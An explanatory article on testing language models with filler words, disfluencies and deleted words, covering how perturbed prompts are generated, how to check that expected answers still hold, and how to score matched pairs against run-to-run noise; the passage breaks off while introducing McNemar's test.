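# Testing Language Models with Filler Words and Missing Words

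## What are human-like word-level perturbations?

Human-like word-level perturbations are controlled changes to a prompt, the text that a language model replies to, that imitate how people talk. People say "um", begin a sentence twice, or leave out small words, while the questions that developers use to measure models are mostly fluent and complete. Testers make these changes to see whether the model's behaviour changes. "Word-level" means that they add, repeat or remove whole words and leave the spelling alone.

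Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, illustrate the idea with a school arithmetic problem. Miguel gets through 2 pads of paper a week, each pad has 30 sheets, and the question is how many sheets he uses every month. The problem's first sentence comes in several versions, among them these:

- Clean: "Miguel uses 2 pads of paper a week."
- With fillers: "Um, Miguel uses 2 pads um, of paper a week."
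- With a word missing: "Miguel uses 2 pads of paper week."

The rest of the problem changes in the same way. For example, "on a pad" becomes "on pad" in the version with missing words. A human reader can solve all three versions. Two pads of 30 sheets make 60 sheets a week, or 240 a month if a month counts as four weeks.

Suppose a model answers 240 to the clean version and 60 to the version with "um". The numbers and the question are the same in both, so the filler may have caused the different answer. If the model gets both versions wrong, the tester learns nothing about fillers, because the model couldn't solve the problem even without one. A single item proves little, so testers repeat the comparison over hundreds of items.

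The clean prompt is the original, fluently written input. The expected answer is the answer or behaviour that the test counts as correct. It is partly a convention, because a tester who treated a month as 30 days would expect about 257 sheets. The clean and perturbed versions of an item form a matched pair when the same model receives both.

Before a model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Inserting "um" adds tokens and leaves most of the old ones in place, while deleting a word removes tokens. The effect of a deletion depends on the word. "A" is a function word, a grammatical word such as an article or preposition, and most readers fill it in without noticing. The "2" in Miguel's problem is a content word, which names a thing, action, quantity or property. Nobody can solve the problem without it, so failing to solve it doesn't indicate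 a flaw in the model.

### Kinds of disfluency

*Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding* (Dinkar, Clavel and Vasilescu, 2023) defines disfluencies as interruptions in the regular flow of speech. The most common are filler words such as "um" and "uh", which add little to the literal content of a sentence. Testers usually count phrases such as "you know" and "I mean" as fillers too.

*Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog* (Liu, Takanobu and colleagues, 2020) sorts disfluencies into four kinds, following earlier speech research. Its examples all start from one traveller's request, "I want to go to Cambridge."

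| Kind | Example | What a listener has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Filled pause | "I want to um go to uh Cambridge." | Pass over the sounds |
| Repeat | "I, I want to go to, go to Cambridge." | Count the repeated words once |
| Restart | "I just I want to go to Cambridge." | Drop the abandoned beginning |
| Repair | "I want to go to Liverpool, sorry I mean Cambridge." | Replace the first city with the second |

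The repair is a different sort of test from the other three because it puts a grammatical but wrong answer into the sentence. A system that picks the first city it finds will book the wrong ticket, and Liu and colleagues designed their repairs to catch that mistake. An "um" adds no competing answer, so a single "disfluency score" that pools repairs with filled pauses can hide which of them caused the errors.

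Researchers use inconsistent terms for these perturbations. Those who describe the form of "uh" may call it an interjection or a filled pause, while those who describe its function may call it a hesitation. Dinkar and colleagues report that Clark and Fox Tree introduced the word "filler" because "filled pause" suggested a gap that the speaker fills with meaningless noise. "Deletion" is more confusing because it has two meanings. In Shriberg's work on speech, it is something a speaker says and then abandons, whereas in model testing it means removing words before the model receives the text.

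Missing words resemble the errors of a hurried typist or an imperfect transcript. They are not a disfluency, because they don't interrupt the flow of speech. Liu and colleagues classify random word deletion as noise and fillers as a characteristic of speech, while Hu and colleagues include dropped articles and prepositions among the surface features that can appear in a voice transcript. Fillers and missing words belong together because a tester can apply both to any written question and usually keep the same expected answer.

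### What a filler can tell a listener

That last "usually" depends on fillers carrying no meaning, and psychologists have a fair amount of evidence that they sometimes do. In an example Dinkar and colleagues take from Brennan and Williams, one person asks to borrow a book and the other replies "um … all right". The words grant permission, but the delay suggests some reluctance, which an immediate "all right" would not. Brennan and Williams also found that fillers, together with the melody and rhythm of speech, affect how sure listeners think a speaker is.

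The same survey describes experiments on how fillers affect what listeners expect to hear next. Fox Tree found that listeners recognised a target word faster after a filler, which suggests that the filler had drawn their attention to the coming words. Arnold and colleagues found that a filler led listeners to expect something not yet mentioned in the conversation, or something hard to describe. Barr and Seyfeddinipur compared "um" with a cough or sniffle of the same length. Listeners were more inclined to expect a new topic after the "um". They also took into account what was new for that particular speaker, which suggests that "um" is more than a noise.

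Researchers disagree about whether speakers send these signals deliberately. On one view, fillers are an accidental by-product of mental effort. Beattie and Butterworth found that speakers were disfluent around words that were improbable in context, even when the researchers controlled for how common the words were, and argued that speakers have some choice about being disfluent. Later studies found evidence for both explanations. The distinction hardly matters to the listener, since an accidental hesitation can be as informative as a deliberate one.

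There is also evidence that people filter disfluencies out. When Fox Tree digitally removed repetitions from recordings, listeners rated the speech as no more or less natural. Lickley and colleagues found that listeners could not say exactly where an interruption had occurred and tended to place it too late. However, Dinkar and colleagues note that these studies mostly deal with more complex disfluencies than "um". They also report Bailey and Ferreira's objection that people interpret speech as it arrives, so they cannot wait for a sentence to end and strip out the disfluencies before interpreting it. The case for treating fillers as pure noise seems weaker than the case against it.

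None of this matters for Miguel's paper, because the number of sheets does not depend on how confident the speaker sounds. It does matter when the prompt expresses a decision. If an assistant asks whether to cancel a booking and the user replies "um … all right", checking once more arguably reflects a better understanding of the user than cancelling at once. Scoring the extra question as an error would penalise good behaviour. A written "um" also lacks the pitch and timing that help a human listener interpret it, so a text model has less information to work with.

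### Where the method came from

The idea of expecting an unchanged answer comes from software engineering. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software by its inputs and outputs, without knowledge of its internals. Testers fill in a grid whose rows are abilities, such as handling negation, and whose columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple items with known answers. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the output, and the model fails if the output changes. In a directional expectation test, the change should move the output in a known direction or not at all. For example, if the tester adds "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline, the model should not rate the tweet as more positive.

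Adding "um" to an arithmetic question is an invariance test. Invariance tests descend from metamorphic testing, in which programmers check the relation between two outputs of a program. The tester does not need to know the right answer, a practical advantage that *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025), a later adaptation of CheckList's perturbations to large language models, also points out. However, a model can pass by giving the same wrong answer twice, so tests of fillers and missing words are more informative when they also have an expected answer. Ribeiro and colleagues' robustness tests for sentiment models used swapped letters and random web addresses and user handles.

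Random word deletion began as a way to enlarge small training sets. In *Easy Data Augmentation* (2019), Wei and Zou made extra training examples by replacing words with synonyms and by inserting, swapping or deleting words at random. In December 2020, Liu and colleagues adapted these operations for LAUG, a toolkit for testing systems that handle requests such as train bookings. They also prevented the random operations from changing the details that the system has to extract, such as the name of the destination, so that the correct label stays the same. They explicitly describe the four random word operations as invariance tests in CheckList's sense. LAUG also generates all four kinds of disfluency in the table above.

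In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) then tested models with deleted and repeated words across a wider range of tasks. They wrote that nobody had yet used word deletion to test robustness, although LAUG already had. One of their deletions turns "How much was a ticket for the Titanic?" into "How much a ticket for the Titanic?" without changing its meaning. They warned that some word-level changes do alter the meaning, so someone has to check that the perturbed item still fits its label.

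By the end of 2021 the operations were available off the shelf. Dhole, Gangal and colleagues (2021), in *NL-Augmenter*, collected 117 text transformations from researchers who contributed code in return for co-authorship. Three of them matter here:

- Speech Disfluency Perturbation inserts "um", "uh", "erm", "ah" and "er" between words.
- Filler Word Augmentation draws on 23 phrases, which range from "you know" to "I think" and "perhaps".
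- Random Word Deletion removes words without regard to their role, and its description warns that the meaning is likely to change.

The second of these is a filler only in a loose sense, because "perhaps" and "most likely" add content by expressing doubt. "Transfer the money" and "perhaps transfer the money" are different instructions, and a careful assistant should treat them differently. Dhole and colleagues say that they loosened the requirement of strict equivalence between original and transformed sentences. So a tester who takes the operation from the library and expects an unchanged answer will record some false failures.

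Hu and colleagues combine the two lines of work in a suite of seventeen operations, eleven for voice and six for keyboard input, and score each perturbed question against its clean version. Fillers and dropped function words have separate operations, so a tester can see the effect of each separately.

### Typos, attacks and "filler tokens"

A typing error changes characters inside a word. If a typist hits the key next to the intended one, "paper" can become "paoer", and the model may receive quite different tokens. A filler leaves "paper" intact, and a deletion either leaves it intact or removes it, so a result about typos does not automatically apply to fillers such as "um". NL-Augmenter has several separate operations for keyboard errors, including one that replaces letters with their neighbours on the keyboard. Some errors are harder to classify. Hu and colleagues include a homophone swap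 that turns "a week" into "a weak". The result is a correctly spelled word that a typist could also produce, but they treat the swap as a transcription error.

Adversarial attacks differ from human-like perturbations in how the tester chooses the change. An attacker searches for an edit that makes a particular model fail, and Moradi and Samwald point out that most such methods need access to the model's structure and internal weights. They regard the results as worst cases that seldom arise in ordinary use. A tester who inserts fillers by a fixed rule chooses them regardless of how the model responds, and so estimates how the model handles a typical untidy prompt. A test that uses only filler words can still be an attack if the tester tries thousands of positions for "um" and keeps the one that breaks the model. Its failure rate would then be a poor estimate of how often the model fails with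 ordinary speakers.

In research on chain-of-thought, where a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, "filler tokens" are meaningless symbols, such as a row of dots, that replace the written reasoning. Researchers use these tokens, which are unrelated to filler words, to test whether a model benefits from the extra computation alone.

### Why dictation has raised the stakes

Speech recognition engineers long treated disfluencies mainly as something to detect and remove, as Dinkar and colleagues describe. Speech now reaches general-purpose language models too. Hu and colleagues list coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which accept dictated instructions, and phone assistants such as Siri and Google Assistant, which pass spoken requests to a language model. The speaker may never proofread the text the model receives.

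That text does not always match what the speaker said. A plain transcript may keep every "um", but dictation tools such as Typeless use a second language model to clean and reformat the request before sending it on. The fillers may then never reach the main model, and the changes worth testing are those made by the cleaning step. A tester therefore has to know what text the product sends to its model before choosing which words to add or remove.

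Voice agents are another reason to test models this way. An agent is a system that can act through other software, for instance by changing a reservation, so a misheard or misread request can cause a booking error as well as a wrong answer. Hu and colleagues tested only single written questions, without tools, so their experiments don't measure how often this happens.

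## How are filler words and deletions generated?

A tester who knows what text reaches the model can make perturbed versions of it in four ways. A program can insert fillers at fixed intervals, insert them at random, or delete words, and a second language model can rewrite the whole prompt. One invented problem is enough to compare them:

> A shop sells 3 boxes of 12 pens each day. How many pens does it sell in 5 days?

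Three boxes of 12 make 36 pens a day, so the expected answer is 180.

### Fillers at fixed intervals

The simplest rule counts words. HIVE (Human Input-Variation Engine), the suite of operations from Hu and colleagues, puts one filler at the start of a question and, by default, another after every four tokens. In their worked example each token is a whole word. The same rule turns the pen problem into this:

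> Um, a shop sells 3 um, boxes of 12 pens uh, each day. How many like, pens does it sell you know, in 5 days?

All the original words remain in their original order, and the tester can halve the number of filler words by changing the interval from four words to eight. But the rule inserts fillers without regard to grammar or to where a speaker would hesitate. It separates "3" from "boxes", just as Hu and colleagues' example separates "30" from "sheets".

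Five fillers in 19 words is also a high rate. On average, HIVE's test questions have 41 words, and the rule adds about nine fillers. The suite's conversational rewrites have roughly eight, which is close enough for the researchers to compare the two.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rate of 5% to 30% of the words instead of an interval, and inserts fillers at "natural pause points". At 10%, the pen problem would get about two fillers, perhaps one at the start of each sentence. The result looks more like speech, but two programs that define a pause point differently will produce different tests at the same rate.

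### Fillers at random

Wang, Khasanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts versus Rules*, describe a random method from Dialpad, a business phone company. They wrote it for a user simulator, a program that plays the customer when developers test a voice agent. The simulator first writes a fluent reply. Just before speech synthesis, a short program goes through the reply and does the following at each boundary between two words:

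1. It checks whether either neighbouring word contains a digit or an "@" sign. If so, it leaves that boundary alone.
2. Otherwise it draws a random number between 0 and 1, and inserts something if the number is below the tendency multiplied by 0.2. The tendency is a setting from 0 to 1 that the tester chooses.
3. A second draw decides what to insert. Half of the insertions are fillers ("um" or "uh"), 30% repeat the start of the next word, as in "I- I need", and the rest are pause markers for the speech synthesiser.

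Because the insertions happen at the last moment, they never enter the conversation history from which the simulator writes its next reply.

The pen problem has 18 boundaries between its 19 words. Six of them touch a number, which leaves 12. At a tendency of 0.5, each of the 12 has a 10% chance of an insertion, so the expected number of insertions is 12 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.2. In one possible result, the first sentence is unchanged and the second becomes "How many um, pens does it sell in 5 days?"

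| Tendency | Expected insertions | Fillers | Repetitions | Pauses | Chance of no insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 28% |
| 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 7% |

These figures leave out the position before the first word, where the program can also put a filler.

The last column matters because unchanged prompts can make a model look more robust than it is. At a tendency of 0.5, more than a quarter of prompts like this one would be unchanged. If fillers change the answer on 10% of the items they are added to, a test set in which 28% of the items are unchanged would show a rate of about 7%. Wang and colleagues' simulated replies were often short, and even at the maximum setting 36% of them had no filler or repetition. A tester should therefore either drop the unchanged items or report how many there were.

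#### The seed

Computers usually produce "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Wang and colleagues use the text of the reply as the seed, so a developer who replays the reply later will get the "um" in the same place without storing anything else.

The drawback is that each text has only one version at each setting. The 1.2 above is an average over many texts of the same shape, but the pen problem would get the same insertions every time. To get ten versions of it, a tester would have to add something like a version number to the seed.

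A higher setting can remove existing insertions as well as add new ones. In one of Wang and colleagues' sample replies, a tendency of 0.25 produced the repetition "But- But", but at 0.5 the repetition was gone and there were two "uh"s elsewhere. If a model fails at one setting and passes at the other, the cause may be the filler's position rather than its amount. In 43% of the replies, all four settings they tried gave identical text.

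#### Whether to protect the numbers

Wang and colleagues protect numbers and email addresses so that the agent isn't penalized for the simulator's errors. If the simulator garbled a phone number, for example, the agent might write down the wrong one.

*SpokenUS* (2026), another spoken user simulator, takes nearly the opposite approach. Its program first makes an utterance disfluent with probability 1 − b^L, where L is the utterance's length and b is a constant below 1, so longer utterances are more likely to contain a disfluency. If b were 0.98 and L counted words, the probability would be about 10% for a 5-word reply and 32% for a 19-word reply. The program then picks one of six kinds of disfluency with equal probability. Corrections always fall on a slot, a detail such as a date or a city that the agent has to extract. For the other five kinds, the program places half of the insertions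 within two words of a slot and spreads the rest evenly over the utterance.

Both choices are defensible, but they test different things. Testing whether a model can handle "12, um, pens" requires placing fillers next to numbers, which Dialpad's rule never does.

Random rules can produce more than fillers. *VocalBench-DF* (2025), a benchmark for speech models, uses random repetitions of sounds as well as words, such as "ca-ca-capital", and converts the text to speech afterwards. *DRIVE* (2025), a generator of in-car dialogues, includes rules for two more complicated disfluencies:

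- For a replacement, the program picks a word, substitutes a synonym or antonym and may add a phrase such as "no sorry". The pen problem might begin "A shop buys, no sorry, sells 3 boxes".
- For a restart, it cuts one request off at a random point and continues with a completely different request.

After the restart, the expected answer used for scoring belongs to the second request, so the tester has to carry that answer over along with the text.

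Random rules of this kind don't account for a sentence's grammar or meaning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can split words that belong together, such as a verb and the pronoun after it, and that it can't produce longer self-corrections.

### Deleting words

Three single deletions from the first sentence of the pen problem range from harmless to destructive:

- **Without "of":** "A shop sells 3 boxes 12 pens each day." This reads like a hasty note. A pedant could take it as three boxes plus 12 loose pens, but nearly everyone would still arrive at 180.
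- **Without "each":** "A shop sells 3 boxes of 12 pens day." The missing word could be "a" or "per", which gives 180. It could also be "one", in which case the problem doesn't say what the shop sells on the other four days. 180 is still the best guess, but the text no longer settles it.
- **Without "12":** "A shop sells 3 boxes of pens each day." As with the "2" in Miguel's problem, the question has no answer without the number, so 180 can no longer be the expected answer.

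Only the third sentence is in perfect English, so a grammar check would pass it even though it is the only one of the three that has lost its answer.

How often a method makes destructive deletions depends on how it picks the words. Moradi and Samwald remove one word at random. Three of the pen problem's 19 words are numbers, so their method would remove a number 16% of the time. *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* (2025) describes randomly deleting 10% of the words in each part of a prompt, such as the role or the instruction. That is about two words for the pen problem, which raises the chance of losing at least one number to 30%. In the paper's example, "a sentiment classification agent" loses its last word, so the model's assigned role becomes "a sentiment classification".

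One remedy is to delete only words that carry little content. By default, HIVE drops every second function word, counting only articles and prepositions as function words. In the pen problem those are "A", "of" and "in", so the rule removes "of", which does no harm. In other sentences the rule can change the meaning. "The price rose to $5" and "The price rose by $5" both become "The price rose $5", which most readers would take to mean "by".

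#### Stop-word lists

Another option is a stop-word list, a ready-made list of very common words that text-analysis programs often discard. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) prints one in full. Deleting every listed word from the pen problem leaves "shop sells 3 boxes 12 pens day. many pens sell 5 days?" The numbers remain, but the list includes both "of" and "each", so the method doesn't distinguish harmless deletions from ambiguous ones. The list also includes "do", "not" and "my", so "Do not cancel my booking" becomes "cancel booking".

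The choice of stopword list also matters. *Stop Removing Stopwords* (2026) compares three widely used English lists, with 198, 318 and 326 words, in the automatic classification of legal opinions. The harm to classification depended on which words a list removed, and the longer lists did not do proportionally more harm. The experiment didn't involve prompts for language models, but it is a good reason to name the exact list when reporting a deletion test.

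Some safeguards come from prompt compression, where developers shorten prompts to save money. *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stop-word filter that never removes negations or question words and leaves names intact. It also describes a stricter filter that uses grammar to keep only nouns, verbs, adjectives, numerals, question words and negations. Either filter would keep the "not" in the booking instruction but would still delete "each" from the pen problem.

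Even a very cautious list of filler words can include one that affects the meaning. Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, tested models that had been compressed to use less memory. They deleted only "filler words" that they considered unnecessary to the meaning, such as "and", "to" and "actually". But "actually" can mark a correction, and deleting it from "Book two, actually three seats" leaves "Book two, three seats", which is no longer a clear request for three. Their illustration also deletes "is" from "What is the capital of France?", which is harmless but stretches the definition of a filler word.

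A fixed word list reduces the number of spoiled items, but no list seems safe for every prompt, because the same word can be padding in one sentence and essential in another.

### Rewriting with a language model

These rules all keep most of the original wording, so they cannot produce the rambling way a person might ask the question aloud. Testers use a second language model to generate that kind of phrasing.

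The easiest approach is to give the model an instruction and no examples. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) describes prompting Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to rewrite a query ten times at each of five levels, from typing errors to "rambling". The researchers kept only five of each ten rewrites because the model sometimes produced duplicates.

Hu and colleagues add examples. They give a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, a description of the speaker's style, a list of fillers, a target share of disfluent words and two written questions with their spoken versions. They also forbid it to answer the question or to change any number, name or unit. For the pen problem, a rewrite in this style might be:

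> So, um, say a shop sells three boxes of pens, like, every day, and there's twelve in a box, right, how many pens is that in, uh, five days?

The rewrite keeps the answer at 180, but it changes the digits to words, merges two sentences into one, and splits "3 boxes of 12 pens" into two separate facts. HIVE's conversational rewrites lengthened the average question from 41 words to 69, and only about eight of the extra words were fillers. If a model fails on such a rewrite, the tester can't tell whether the fillers contributed. *perturber* (2026), a catalogue and service for text perturbations, includes a similar warning about free paraphrasing, which can even improve accuracy.

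HIVE's single-feature rules avoid that problem. Hu and colleagues again use a fixed rule to remove the fillers from a rewrite, because a language model might also rephrase the rest of the question.

The amount is also hard to control. Hu and colleagues asked for disfluencies at roughly 5% of words in the conversational style, but a 69-word passage with eight fillers is nearer 12%. Wang and colleagues found too few disfluencies when they prompted models to play disfluent callers, so a percentage in a prompt is best treated as a rough target.

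A rewrite can also change the question without looking wrong. "A shop sells three boxes, like, twelve pens each day" sounds natural, but it suggests 12 pens a day and an answer of 60. Hu and colleagues used another copy of Qwen2.5-7B to compare rewrites with their originals, and it rated 89% of the conversational rewrites and 94% of the more formal ones as still asking the same question. These figures are rough because of the model used as the judge.

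#### Fine-tuning on real speech

Researchers can train a model on disfluent speech instead of describing it in a prompt. *Enhancing Naturalness in LLM-Generated Utterances through Disfluency Insertion* (Hassan, Lison and Halvorsen, 2024) uses transcripts from Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations, and pairs each disfluent utterance with a cleaned version. It then trains the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on about 32,500 of these pairs to turn the clean text back into the disfluent one. The training method is LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged.

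Several earlier systems also generated disfluencies. In 2010 Marge and colleagues used rules to insert them into the output of a dialogue system. In 2020 Yang and colleagues used a planner to choose the positions and a generator to write the words. In 2022 Passali and colleagues went back to random positions, with repetitions, replacements and restarts much like those in *DRIVE*.

Hassan and colleagues compared the model's output word by word with the real transcripts of 3,610 utterances it had not seen in training. The model reproduced 86% of the speakers' disfluent words, but only 52% of the words it made disfluent matched the speakers'. A mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake, since the speaker could have hesitated somewhere else. It's harder to justify the number of filled or silent pauses, since the model produced 12.9 per utterance and people produced 5.0. The counts for repetitions,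 substitutions and similar disfluencies were much closer, at 5.0 per utterance for the model and 4.2 for people.

The disfluencies were meant to make virtual characters sound more spontaneous, not to test models. In a study, 41 listeners rated disfluent conversations as more spontaneous than fluent ones (2.91 versus 2.58 out of 5) but less intelligible (4.23 versus 4.42). The fluent and disfluent clips contained different conversations, so some of the difference may come from the content.

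This approach appeals to testers because the positions come from real speakers. However, the training data also determines the amount, and testers have no simple setting to lower it.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Control | Reproducibility | Cost of generation | Risk of changing the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fillers at fixed intervals | Exact amount and position | Same text every time | Almost nothing | Low where the words state facts |
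| Fillers at random | Average amount only | Same text with the same seed | Almost nothing | Low, and lower still away from numbers |
| Deletion at random | Number of words, but not which ones | Same text with the same seed | Almost nothing | High |
| Deletion from a list | Kind of word | Same text with the same list and rule | Almost nothing | Depends on the list and the prompt |
| Prompted rewriting | Weak | Only if the tester saves the text | One model call or more per batch | About 6% to 11% of HIVE's spoken rewrites |
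| Fine-tuned rewriting | Weak, learned from the training data | Only if the tester saves the text | Training, then a model call per item | Hassan and colleagues did not test it on questions with fixed answers |

The cost column is slightly misleading for deletion. A program can delete words from a thousand prompts in a second, but a person may need hours to remove the prompts that lost a number. For a small test set, choosing the deletions by hand could be quicker.

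No single method is likely to suit every test, and *SpokenUS* combines two. A program adds fillers and repetitions by rule, and a language model writes only the corrections and restarts, because these require new wording. The model's mistakes are therefore limited to corrections and restarts.

Researchers who use a rewriter should save its output. Hu and colleagues gave two models the same instructions for tidying a transcript, and the results matched word for word on only 4.5% of the questions. They therefore generated each set of spoken questions once and stored it, so that every model they tested received the same text.

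## How does a tester know that a changed answer is a failure?

A changed answer is a failure only if the question's correct answer has stayed the same. The pen-shop problem no longer has the same answer once "12" is missing, so the tester has to check the altered questions before counting errors. Even then, the model might have changed its answer even if the question had been left alone, or the scoring program might have marked a correct answer wrong.

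### Does the expected answer still hold?

The easiest safeguard is to stop the program from changing certain text. Hu and colleagues change only the body of a question, leaving the option letters of a multiple-choice item and the instructions on answer format as they were. In a programming task, they change the description but not the function's name, its inputs or the worked examples. Rules like these protect whatever a program can recognise, such as a digit or a line of code. They won't protect the "to" in "rose to $5", because a program can't easily distinguish a "to" that matters from one that doesn't.

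People can also check by hand whether an edit changed an item's meaning. Moradi and Samwald had three annotators check the results of random word deletion, synonym replacement and added or removed negations. Where the meaning had changed, the annotators corrected the expected answer if they could and discarded the item if they couldn't. For example, if a film review loses the "not" from "not worth watching", it is still a good test item, but the expected label is now positive. If an instruction to an agent loses a necessary detail, the corrected answer may be a request for that detail.

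Checking took about a minute per item, so the annotators stopped once they had 200 usable items from each of five datasets. With one word deleted, they read between 219 and 261 items per dataset, so 77% to 91% were usable. With up to four words deleted, they read between 351 and 468, and fewer than half were usable in four of the five datasets.

Moradi and Samwald also ran a user study with 20 participants, who saw each perturbed text next to the original. In the first part, each participant judged 30 samples with changes that should be harmless, such as typing errors, repeated words and wrong verb forms. On average, they found 94% of these understandable and unchanged in meaning. In the second part, each participant judged 20 samples changed by four riskier methods: word deletion, synonym replacement, negation and reordering. Of these, 39% still made sense and fitted the expected answer,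 12% made sense but needed a different answer, and 49% no longer made sense.

That 49% is hard to reconcile with the annotators' results. They found at least two thirds of the single-change items usable for each of the three methods they reviewed. Reordering, which they didn't review, may account for some of the gap. The participants may also have seen samples with several changes, or been stricter than the annotators. The study pools the four methods, so 39% is not an estimate for deletion alone.

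#### Language models as judges

Human review takes a minute per item, which is impractical for large test sets, so Hu and colleagues had a language model judge HIVE's rewrites. The judge answered yes or no to whether a rewrite kept the original's facts, quantities, conditions and question. It passed 94% of the rewrites in the style of a prepared talk and 89% of the conversational ones, but only 73% of the compressed questions, which a model had shortened from spoken questions into textbook form.

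Hu and colleagues kept the rejected items in their main results but also calculated the losses without them. Excluding these items reduced the loss from 24.1% of the clean accuracy to 14.9% for compressed questions, and from 7.4% to 7.0% for conversational ones. If the judge is reliable, changed meanings explain a good part of the loss from compression but very little of the loss from conversational phrasing.

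The judge was the same model that wrote most of the rewrites, so it may have missed its own misreadings. Hu and colleagues read 20 conversational questions that the judge had passed and that Llama-3.1-8B got wrong after solving the clean version. In 3 of the 20, the rewrite had changed the meaning. Faulty rewrites are concentrated among the apparent failures, because a model that correctly answers an altered question is marked wrong, so this 15% rate can't be applied to all the passed rewrites. A tester who has time to read only some of the items should therefore start with the failures.

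*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger judge, GPT-5, to check 2,400 items with typos, split or merged words, or deleted stop words. GPT-5 found that the change had affected something essential in only five items, a pass rate of 99.8%. This happened, for example, when a change broke up "greater than" or deleted an "of" or "to" between two quantities.

Three experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with the judge on 94% of items. Since the judge rejected almost nothing, most of the other 6% were presumably items that the experts rejected and the judge passed. The true share of spoiled items could therefore be closer to 5% than 0.2%, which matters when a tester is trying to measure an effect of only a few points.

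### Counting with matched pairs

Once the items are valid, the tester scores both answers in each matched pair, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For N items, the matched-pair difference is:

> Δ = (1/N) × Σ (perturbed score − clean score)

Each item adds −1 to the sum if the model got it right before the perturbation and wrong after it, +1 in the opposite case, and 0 if the score stayed the same. A change from one wrong answer to another therefore adds 0. Δ equals the difference between the two accuracies, but the paired scores also show how many items changed in each direction.

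Researchers report Δ in percentage points or as a share of the clean accuracy. Falls from 80% to 76% and from 40% to 36% are both 4 percentage points, but the first is a relative loss of 5% and the second a relative loss of 10%. Hu and colleagues use both measures in one table, with points for each benchmark and a relative change in the overall column, which they calculate from the geometric mean of the six benchmarks' relative accuracies. Compression lowers accuracy by 15.3 points on average, or 24.1% in relative terms, so a reader who mistakes the second figure for points will overstate the loss by more than half.

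### How the HIVE experiment works

Hu and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4. These are small models, and the researchers warn against treating the size of the losses as an estimate for a leading commercial assistant. The questions came from six benchmarks:

- GSM8K, GSM-Symbolic and GSM1k contain school arithmetic problems, which a program scores by comparing the final number. The last two are rebuilt versions of GSM8K, so a model is less likely to have seen their questions in training.
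- HumanEval asks for short Python functions, and a program runs each function to see whether it passes a set of tests.
- The science and mathematics part of MMLU-Pro and TruthfulQA are multiple choice, so a program only has to compare letters.

Average accuracy on the clean questions ranged from 33% on MMLU-Pro to 72% on GSM8K. Each run used 200 items per benchmark, or all 164 for HumanEval, and the researchers repeated everything with five seeds. The seed determines which items are drawn and any random choices in the rewriting. Besides the seventeen perturbations, the researchers ran two controls, one that moved the question in front of its context and another that shuffled the answer options. Five models, five seeds, 1,164 items and 19 conditions give about 550,000 scored outputs.

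### Why the same prompt can get a different answer

Hu and colleagues also gave the models the same clean questions twice. Between the two runs, 7.5% of the answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. This is the experiment's noise floor, and a perturbation has to flip more answers than that before the flips are evidence that it had an effect.

The researchers had tried to prevent such flips with greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable token instead of picking with some randomness, as it normally does. In theory, the same prompt should then produce the same answer every time.

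In practice, rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the computer adds the numbers. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, the 16-bit number format that HIVE's models used. In this format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half of that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts from 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time, each is less than half of the gap, so the total rounds back to 1 both times.

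A language model performs many additions for each token, and their order can depend on the type of graphics chip, the number of chips and how many prompts the software processes together. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how the same prompt can produce different text when the software processes it in a batch rather than alone.

Most of the time this is harmless because one token is well ahead of the rest. But in one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once the model writes a different word, the rest of its answer can also differ.

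Hu and colleagues attribute the flips to changes in the order in which numbers are added and to batching, in which the software pads shorter prompts to the length of the longest. Adding or deleting words changes a prompt's length and so can change the padding. A comparison of clean and perturbed prompts will therefore include some of this noise, even if the words themselves have no effect on the model's answer.

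The noise has much less effect on overall accuracy, because flips in opposite directions mostly cancel. Yuan and colleagues ran two of HIVE's models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with twelve combinations of chips and batch sizes. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.94 percentage points for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen. If 7.5% of answers flipped at random between any two runs on 500 items, the expected standard deviation would be about 0.9 points, so that flip rate is compatible with the measured values.

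With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation fell to 0.13 points for Llama and practically zero for Qwen. Using 32-bit numbers takes more memory and computing time but is probably worthwhile for a small test set. Otherwise, the tester should run the clean prompts at least twice and report the flip rate. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once and acknowledge that their estimate of prompt sensitivity is an upper bound because it includes any noise between runs.

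### Is the difference larger than chance?

Suppose a tester adds fillers to 200 questions. The model's answers to 15 questions go from right to wrong, 9 go from wrong to right, and the other 176 keep their scores. The net change in accuracy is (9 − 15)/200, or −3 percentage points, while 24 of the 200 answers, or 12%, flip.

McNemar's test is the standard way to check whether such a loss could be luck. It ignores the 176 unchanged items and treats each of the 24 flips as the toss of a fair coin. If the perturbation had no tendency to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 9, in either direction, would occur about 31% of the time:

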